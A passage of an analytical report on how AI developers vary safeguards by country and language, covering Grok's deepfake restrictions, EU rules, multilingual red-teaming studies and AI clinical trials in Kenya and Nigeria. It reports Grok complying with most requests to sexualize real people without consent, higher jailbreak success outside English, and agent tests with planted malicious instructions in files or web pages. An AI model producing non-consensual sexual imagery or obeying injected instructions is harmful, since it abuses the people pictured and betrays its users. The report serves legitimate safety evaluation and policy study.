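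A geoblock also depends on the user's location, but the person harmed is usually someone else. Rachel Morrogh of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre made this point in the Law Society Gazette article *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026). Even if Ireland banned such images, a man in a country without a ban could still make one of a woman in Dublin and post it where her colleagues would see it. A man in Ireland could also use a VPN to appear to be in such a country.

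### Whether Grok's limits held

Journalists soon found gaps in the new limits. On 15 January, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that free users could still edit images, even though editing had been restricted to paying customers, and that the tool produced bikini pictures for a free account in California. The next day, The Guardian described turning photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and posting the videos on X.

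The non-profit AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, adds that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. Grok refused when Euronews asked it for a sexual image on 20 January.

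Reuters ran the most informative test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other wearing clothes, and asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and in 17 of those cases the reporters had said the picture would be used to degrade someone. In late January it complied with 29 of 43. The drop from 82 to 67 percent may be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so much stronger safeguards than Grok's were possible.

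None of these tests shows whether the geoblock worked, because the published results do not compare countries with and without it. Reuters, for instance, gave no separate figures for its American and British reporters.

By March, xAI no longer defended a difference between countries. Its lawyers wrote that it had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing "globally", on both X and Grok's website, since at least 20 January. If so, the different rules X had announced lasted less than a week. But the Reuters reporters made their second round of requests after 20 January.

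The lawyers were responding to a lawsuit against xAI and X by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge found reasonable grounds to doubt that the safeguards worked. The judge also noted that the companies denied Grok could produce illegal images while arguing that no one could guarantee complete compliance.

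The Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from generating images that undress Netherlands residents without their explicit consent. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). PPC Land says this limit applies to each of the three defendant companies. A company that ignored the order would reach the limit in 100 days, so the penalty might not deter one that valued the feature highly.

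Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the ruling applies worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. The order itself covers only Dutch residents, but the practical argument is a good one. Because the order protects the people pictured, wherever the user is, the safeguard is very hard to limit to one country. Blocking Dutch users would not satisfy the order, since someone in Brazil could upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht. Unless xAI can identify Dutch residents or verify consent, it has to block such requests everywhere.

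In June, months after xAI's promises, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the deepfakes showed celebrities and an American politician, and that guides to evading the limits were circulating publicly. It also says that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

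### The European ban on nudification

The EU responded by adding a prohibition to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

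According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the ban covers apps made for undressing people and also applies to general chatbots and image generators, unless they have adequate technical safeguards against such use. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model, which anyone can download and modify, becomes responsible for the result. The ban's text, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so many of January's bikini pictures may fall outside it.

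*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Using an invented person avoided harming a real one, but the test therefore cannot show whether a site would detect missing consent. Enforcement may also differ within the EU. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

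It is too early to tell whether the ban will change what developers offer elsewhere, but nudification sites have a strong incentive to keep operating outside Europe. The EU accounted for 6.3 million of the ten sites' more than 38 million visits in October, so they could lose all their EU traffic and still keep five-sixths of the total. The ban also does not stop someone outside Europe from undressing a European in an image, whereas the Dutch order does protect residents of the Netherlands from this.

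Existing law has been slow to produce a result. In January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. As of 3 December, Vergnolle still considered the outcome open. She found no mention of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports.

### The right to refuse AI training

Developers have more openly varied their treatment of personal data according to local law. In 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts and that they could object, as the GDPR allows. That June it postponed the plan at the request of the Irish data protection authority. In September, Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company gave Europeans this option because of their law and did not offer it to Australians.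 Meta had already built the objection form, but Australians had no legal right to object and so got less than the company's best practice.

Brazil, a large market outside Europe, obtained similar terms through its regulator. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data or be fined 50,000 reais a day. The authority objected that Meta had made it hard for people to refuse. Meta switched off some of its AI tools in Brazil. At the end of August the authority lifted the order after Meta agreed to notify users, make refusal simpler and leave out the data of people under 18. The agreement did not extend these changes to Australians.

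Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 and kept the objection form. In December 2025, it began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements people see, except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users elsewhere could opt out only by avoiding the assistant.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, narrowed the gap between its European and American users by reducing protection for Europeans. In September 2024, users noticed that LinkedIn was training AI on their data by default. Americans could opt out of future training, but LinkedIn did not use data from the EU or Switzerland, and it soon suspended training on British data after the UK regulator raised concerns. In November 2025, it began training on data from the EU, Switzerland, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong unless users opted out. Users in Europe and the United States now have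 a similar opt-out, and European law did not lead LinkedIn to extend its original, stricter treatment of European data to other countries.

### Products that Europeans receive late

Some developers have responded to strict rules by delaying products where those rules apply. Google launched its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in most of the world in May 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland until early 2025. Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought them to iPhones there the following spring.

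Meta's exclusion lasted longer. In July 2024 it announced that it would withhold its coming open models that process images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred companies and individuals in the EU from using those models directly, but let them use products that others had built on the models, such as an American company's app. The exclusion therefore did little to protect European consumers from any risks the models carried.

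These delays did not clearly leave anyone with less protection, although people elsewhere were the first to encounter any defects. They show that developers treat markets differently when they consider a law burdensome. But the laws may not have caused every delay, because a company that wants weaker rules has an interest in blaming existing ones.

### Children and teenagers

Protections for minors differ because countries disagree about what children need and who should check their age. After Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users. California now requires some chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and to repeat the reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Kurtenbach notes that the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's access to chatbots.

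Strict privacy rules can delay safeguards as well as products. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from people's behaviour whether they were under 18, so that ChatGPT could apply stronger safeguards to teenagers. It said the feature would reach the EU some weeks later because of regional requirements. Until then, teenagers in the EU lacked a safeguard that American teenagers had, but they had more privacy because OpenAI was not analyzing their behaviour to estimate their age.

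### Chinese apps at home and abroad

The best-documented differences between domestic and overseas versions of a Chinese app are between ByteDance's Douyin, which operates in China, and TikTok, which operates elsewhere. Both use AI to select videos. Since September 2021, Douyin has limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them between 10 pm and 6 am. In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for everyone under 18, but teenagers can enter a passcode to keep watching. Chinese regulators had been pressing companies to restrict children's screen time, while TikTok faced no equivalent pressure in most countries. ByteDance clearly could build the stricter version, but it is less clear whether withholding it abroad lowers the safety standard, because many parents and teenagers would consider a compulsory curfew excessive.

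China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, likewise apply to services for the public in China but not to services for users abroad. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, offers AI companions through separate apps, Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a human to take over when a user of a companion app expresses suicidal intent. MiniMax could comply with such a rule in Xingye without adding the same safeguard to Talkie.

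Many of the controls on Chinese chatbots, however, suppress political criticism rather than prevent harm. A foreign version is no less safe for answering questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A simple count of refusals would mix censorship with safeguards such as crisis responses and child protection, so anyone comparing two versions has to separate them.

### Businesses, governments and consumers

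Some of the largest differences are between customers in the same country. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API by default, and it promises the same to companies that buy ChatGPT for their employees. It does train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it train on their chats but did not change its commercial customers' terms. An office worker's questions may therefore be better protected at work than at home. The law does not require companies to get better terms than consumers, but companies can refuse to buy a product that might train on their confidential data, while a consumer has little bargaining power.

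Governments can also negotiate safeguards with developers. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected agencies could receive exceptions to its usage rules, for example to analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on disinformation campaigns and weapons design. A year later it introduced models for US national security that refuse less often when they handle classified material. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

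An exception for a government can be reasonable, since an analyst who studies terrorist messages needs a model that will read them. But the people most at risk are those the agency watches or targets, who have no part in the contract. As with the woman in Dublin whose photograph a stranger edits abroad, the safeguard depends on who is using the AI, even though someone else needs the protection.

It is more useful to compare a developer's safeguards with its competitors' than with its own best practice, because different uses need different safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) notes that the Defense Department said it would begin using Grok in its military systems the same week X announced limits on the chatbot. The department evidently did not think the failure of Grok's consumer safeguards disqualified it.

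### Safeguards that reached everyone

Developers have also extended protections far beyond the places where they faced pressure. In October 2025 Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for all users under 18, after American families had sued it over harm to their children. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in January 2026, shortly before New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against it went to trial. The pause also covered teenagers in the Philippines, where no rule required it.

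OpenAI's response to Italy in 2023 varied by region. It added an age check for users in Italy and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their personal data in training. It gave users everywhere a setting to turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. OpenAI introduced this setting three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, which suggests that Italian pressure helped, though companies worried about confidential data had been asking for something similar.

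In these cases, publicity and the risk of further lawsuits seem to have mattered more than the cost of running two versions. A company that had admitted a danger to American teenagers would have found it awkward to leave the same feature on for teenagers in the Philippines. The global restrictions that xAI described to the Amsterdam court also followed an outcry from several governments at once, so they cannot be credited to any single country.

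### Which prediction the cases fit

| Case | Who had less protection | Main reason for the difference | Below the developer's own best practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's road tests | People on Arizona's roads | Avoiding a permit | Yes, after it removed the second employee |
| Grok's geoblock | People whose pictures users could generate in countries without a ban | Company policy | Yes |
| Meta's objection form | Users in countries without a right to object | Law | Yes |
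| Withheld products | Unclear | Law, or bargaining over it | No |
| Douyin and TikTok | Teenagers outside China | Law and official pressure | Yes, if a strict limit counts as better |
| Training on conversations | Consumers everywhere | Commercial policy | Yes |
| Government versions | People whom agencies watch or target | The customer's needs | Depends on the use |

These cases support a modest version of the pessimists' prediction. Only Uber moved to escape a rule. The others mostly stayed where they were and protected people only as far as the law or a powerful customer required. Nearly all the differences involve settings, forms, filters or contract terms, which are cheap and can be applied to some users and not others. The earlier cost model predicted that developers would drop such safeguards first.

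The Brussels effect is weaker than Bradford's theory might suggest, at least for these safeguards. Because of European law, Meta offered Europeans an objection form that it did not offer Australians, while LinkedIn moved its treatment of Europeans closer to American practice. The Dutch order against Grok is the best candidate for a legal rule with worldwide effects, but it would have them only if xAI complies and cannot tell Dutch faces from others.

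Like the drug-trial scandals, however, these cases are a biased sample, because journalists rarely report on a safeguard that works the same way across countries. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers make 100 decisions about safeguards and treat countries differently in 10 of them. If journalists report five of those 10 decisions and three of the other 90, readers might conclude that developers vary most safeguards, when the true share is a tenth. We therefore cannot use the table to estimate how often developers vary their safeguards.

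The record can also understate how much safeguards vary. Most of these comparisons are between Europe and the United States or Australia, where reporters, regulators and campaigners can discover a difference and complain about it. If a developer quietly ran a weaker filter in Angola, the difference might never be reported. The cases are therefore better evidence of what developers are willing to do than of how people in the poorest countries fare.

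Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing which safeguard to study before any scandal. They could choose, for example, the AI Act's requirement that generative AI output carry a machine-readable mark. Jarovsky reports that the grace period for systems already on the EU market ended on 2 December 2026. Researchers could check for the mark in the comparison of Lisbon and Luanda suggested earlier, and publish the results whether or not they found a difference.

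## Whether the same safeguards work in every language

A developer can use the same safeguards in every country and still protect people unequally, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, gave unsafe answers to 18 percent of harmful prompts in English and 41 percent in Yoruba. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as in English, so such a gap is avoidable.

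### How one safeguard comes to protect people unequally

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of dangerous requests and suitable replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in its brief on weapons and hacking, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), that this training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. For most languages, then, developers rely on the model to apply what it learned in English.

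The same safeguards work in a language such as Hausa only if the model detects danger in a request as it would in the English equivalent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested for this by examining models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a model computes from a text. Prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with harm in English. This weak connection would help explain unsafe replies in those languages, but the evidence is correlational and does not prove that it causes them.

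A separate filter could catch what the model misses if the filter works in the user's language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model classifies content according to a policy its customers write. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the model's scores on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, but cautions that these scores do not directly measure how well it classifies content.

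*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, tested filters more directly. The researchers put 30 questions about seeking asylum to three chatbots in English and Farsi, then had three filters score the answers against a written policy. When only the language of the policy changed, the score from a filter called Glider changed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36 to 53 percent of cases. Scores from a second filter, FlowJudge, changed much less but were too generous. A bilingual researcher gave the chatbot Mistral Small an average of 4.10 out of 5 for its English answers and 3.55 for its Farsi ones. FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave the English answers 4.20 and the Farsi ones 4.65. It was most lenient with the set of answers that the researcher rated worst, though the test was small and had only one human rater.

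Some harms also depend on where a person is or has come from. Advising a traveller in trouble to contact their embassy is usually sensible, but the same advice could lead to a political refugee's arrest or deportation, and a general safety policy would not flag it. Training on more languages would not solve this unless the examples included such situations.

### Ten languages and two models

A joint test by government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union found that safeguards in other languages were only slightly weaker than in English. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, which ran until February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about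 violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. Another AI model and people who knew the language both graded the answers, and the human grade counted when the two disagreed.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. The institutes did not reveal which was which. For both models, results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English, and protection of intellectual property was generally strongest. Results for individual languages varied much more than the averages show.

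| Language | Result | Jailbreaks tested? |
|---|---|---|
| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts | Yes |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7 percent of the time on one model and 33 percent on the other, against 26.3 and 23 percent in English | Yes |
| Korean | Of 127 jailbreaks that succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 worked in Korean and 29 in English | Yes |
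| Swahili | At least one model handled only about half of jailbreaks acceptably; the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories | Yes |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 comparisons, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not | No |
| Cantonese | No significant difference from English | No |

The Japanese results show that an overall score can hide a large weakness in one category. Jailbreaks made up 251 of the 699 prompts in the full set, so if a model did equally well in both languages on everything else, a 37-point gap on jailbreaks would lower its overall Japanese score by only about 13 points. That is within the range the institutes reported, yet jailbreaks worked on this model more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. The good results for Farsi and Cantonese are less reassuring because the institutes did not try jailbreaks in either language.

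The failures in Farsi were often in the details of the answer. When asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making illegal guns, a model advised English speakers to avoid contact and report the neighbour, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour directly.

On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the safest language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other. But a model can also appear safe because it has not understood the question. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports a similar problem with Aya 101, a model that seemed 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English but understood little Yoruba. If a developer improves a model's Yoruba without also improving its safety training, the model could become more dangerous in that language.

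Translation also affected the results. One prompt about imitating someone's handwriting used the word "forge" in English but a more neutral word for "copy" in Malay. A model that refused the English prompt and helped with the Malay one was not necessarily less safe in Malay, because the Malay request was more innocent.

The grading model missed many failures. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 81 of the first model's answers and 30 of the second's to be unacceptable. The grading model flagged only 41 and 11 of these. A developer that relied on it would have missed about half of the first model's failures and nearly two-thirds of the second's.

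Mistral Large and Gemma 2 both date from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable models, so the rates are a poor guide to how today's chatbots behave. But the problems with averages, translation and automatic grading could affect a test of any model.

### AI agents in nine languages

The same network of institutes later tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which two models attempted in English and eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as posting a set of prepared messages when one of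 them included a password. All the tools were simulated.

Both agents did badly in every language. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 percent. The smaller one passed 14 to 35 percent, averaged about 23 percent, and did worse than the larger model in every language. With the two models combined, the pass rate was about 40 percent in English and about 35 percent across all nine languages. English's small advantage came from the larger model alone. If both models had scored 57 percent in every language, the results would have been equal but still poor.

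An agent could fail a task by causing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or, in some cases, by being unable to operate the tools, which translation errors sometimes broke. A low score therefore does not mean that an agent caused harm in every task it failed. Each model attempted the 156 tasks only once per language. Chance alone could move a score of 46 percent by about 8 points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

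Automatic grading was less reliable for agents than for chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two grading models disagreed with people about 23 and 28 percent of the time. According to Seah and colleagues, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In at least Telugu and Swahili, poor automatic grading is likely to coincide with a shortage of human testers, which may tempt developers to rely on automatic grading.

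### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It combines the results for all seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53 percent on claude.ai.

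The combined rate still limits how large the gap between languages could be. Suppose Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each of the seven languages and all the failures occurred in Hindi. The model would then have failed on about 3 percent of Hindi requests on claude.ai and about 37 percent through the API. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but the combined API rate cannot rule it out. The claude.ai rate allows only a small gap on these requests.

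Some evidence suggests that the differences really are small. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across seven languages and a harmless response rate of 97.84 percent. However, these figures are for single requests, and the joint test found the largest gaps when people tried to trick the models. All seven languages in Anthropic's 2026 test also have tens of millions of speakers and a substantial presence online, so good results in a language like Korean are weak evidence about one like Hausa. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found inconsistency across 12 South Asian languages, which is another reason for caution.

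The October 2026 study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin covers languages that Anthropic's test leaves out, but it tested older models. Three of the six, from Meta and Alibaba, scored 12 to 15 points lower on safety in Pidgin than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no gap. The best current products probably handle plain requests about equally well across major languages. It is not known whether the gap has narrowed for low-resource languages or for determined attempts to get around safeguards.

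### Which languages researchers test

Independent research has concentrated on the same few languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. Of the datasets in these papers, 89.7 percent included at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and 7.7 percent included one from the group with almost none. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. The review left out most papers about a single language, so it may have missed some local work, but only studies that compare languages can reveal a safety gap between them.

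Safety tests can cover many languages and still miss harms specific to a place. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 37 sets of test questions published from 2019 to 2026. It found that test designers often translated English prompts instead of collecting local ones, combined scores in ways that hid differences between languages, and included few local harms.

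The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this criticism. It says that most safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that the problem may lie in the models, the filters or both. For tests about weapons and hacking, it recommends reporting results by language instead of as a single score. Anthropic, a founding member, did not report results by language for its broader test of harmful requests, which the recommendation does not strictly cover.

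### A technical limit or a double standard

Developers can reasonably reply that unequal performance reflects a technical limit, not a double standard. They cannot test 7,000 languages in depth, and safety training does not carry over predictably from one language to another. Some tests also require rare expertise. To check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs people who understand both the biology and the language. Each additional translator or translation service increases the risk that dangerous details will leak, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions. The Forum therefore proposes full coverage for some priority languages, basic coverage for others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones.

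X had a working block on sexualized images and applied it only where the law required, whereas a developer without a reliable Hausa filter has none to apply. In London's terms, equal protection in Hausa may not yet be practically attainable.

A shortage of Hausa text may excuse a developer for not closing a safety gap, but it is a weaker excuse for not measuring one. The joint test used at most 699 prompts per language, and for Telugu, one native speaker corrected the machine translation and graded the answers. A test this small can't give a precise result, but it would clearly show a gap as large as the one in Japanese jailbreaks. A company that sells subscriptions in a language can afford a test of this size, even if it can't afford a full set of tests on weapons.

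A developer also needs to measure failure rates in each language to justify which gaps it closes first. Suppose it has 10 million users in French, where its safeguards fail 1 percentage point more often than in English, and 1 million in Hausa, where they fail 20 points more often. If each user makes one dangerous request a year, closing the French gap would prevent 100,000 failures and closing the Hausa gap would prevent 200,000. The developer should therefore start with Hausa, the smaller market, if the costs are similar. A developer that has never tested Hausa cannot make this comparison, so it cannot honestly claim that it spent its money where it would protect the most people.

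It is also becoming harder for developers to claim ignorance. Through the Forum, they have acknowledged that safety can be worse outside English, and the New Delhi commitments of February 2026 recognize the need for tests in neglected languages. A company that knows this and still sells a chatbot in an untested language is choosing to expose its users to a risk it has not measured. That may be defensible if the product helps them a great deal, but calling the gap a technical limit does not justify failing to tell them about it.

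The Canadian researchers who graded the Telugu answers in the joint test suggested that if developers have not rigorously tested a model in Telugu, its safest reply to most of the prompts would be that it does not understand the language. Giving that reply to every question would deprive Telugu speakers of help with homework or a job application in order to prevent much rarer harms. A developer could instead warn users that it has not tested the chatbot's safeguards in Telugu, and limit the chatbot's answers on the most dangerous subjects until it has.

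Some developers limit the languages they officially support. One of the two models in the joint test listed only English, though it could answer in others. Its maker could fairly say that a firm that downloads the model should test it before offering it in Swahili. The same disclaimer would be much less convincing from a company that advertises its own chatbot in Kenya and lets people use it in Swahili, because those users have no practical way to test its safeguards.

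## When the alternative is no service: AI in under-resourced clinics

The argument for accepting weaker safeguards is strongest in clinics without a doctor. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If an AI system occasionally gives bad advice but prevents many more mistakes than it causes, a developer could leave patients worse off by holding it back until it is as safe there as it would be in an American hospital. Tests of language models in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria give this argument only limited support.

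### Two studies in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the clinical officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice.

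From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over about 39,600 visits. (The paper's headline figure is 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. It is less clear that patients benefited. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

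OpenAI paid for this study and helped analyze it. Four days after the study ended, Agweyu and colleagues, a team that included some Penda staff, began a stricter trial with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment failures within 14 days. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 percent).

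NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics. Some adjustment was needed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Study co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

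### A stronger safeguard in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a similar tool at two private clinics in Kano, the Nigerian city where Pfizer ran its Trovan trial. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then independently examined and treated every patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. Because the health workers did not treat anyone, bad advice from the model could not affect a patient's treatment.

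The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The raters in the first Nairobi study also saw only written records, which can make care look better than it is when a tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. This casts some doubt on the error reductions that study found.

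Researchers in Rwanda have been more cautious. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers to test models without involving patients. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a further study in which health workers record consultations on their phones, a model suggests a diagnosis and whether to refer the patient, and experts judge the suggestions. Because the model analyzes the conversation only after it has ended (*Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models*), the main risk to these patients is to their privacy.

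### Who protected the patients

| Study | Who approved it | Consent | Main protection for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Kenyan ethics committee, health ministry and other authorities | Penda's general form | Clinicians made the final decision; Penda reviewed reports of harm |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Kenyan ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission | Individual written consent that mentioned AI | As above, plus an independent board that could recommend stopping the trial |
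| Abaluck and colleagues | Ethics committees at Yale and in Kano State | Individual consent | A doctor treated every patient |

In the first Nairobi study, consent covered the use of a patient's records. The researchers excluded about 22 percent of eligible visits from the analysis because the patients had not agreed to the general consent form. But Penda was introducing the tool regardless of the study, so those patients could still see a clinical officer who was using it. The ethics committee did not require further consent because the research itself changed nobody's care. That is a reasonable view of a clinic updating its software, but many patients would probably care more about whether AI influenced their prescription than about whether researchers read their anonymous records.

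In the same study, the closest parallel to a placebo group was the clinicians without the tool. The software still checked all their visits and logged alerts, but did not show them to the clinicians. One young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on screen.

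The hidden alerts are easier to defend than the placebos in Bangkok because doctors already knew that zidovudine worked, but nobody knew whether AI Consult did. An alert was also weak evidence that a patient was in danger, since about 40 percent of visits in the comparison group ended with an unresolved red alert. Still, the researchers could have shown every clinician a short list of the most serious warnings, such as very low oxygen, without weakening the comparison much.

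### Whether Americans would have had the same tool

American developers also test health AI on American patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a US trial run through the Google Health app. An ethics board approved the trial, and every participant consented. The AI agent only helped people prepare for an appointment, so it carried less risk than one that comments on prescriptions.

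A trial of AI Consult would probably have been possible in the United States under similar conditions. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice, but the FDA's 2022 guidance did not extend this exemption to software for time-critical decisions. An American hospital might therefore have needed FDA permission for the most important alerts.

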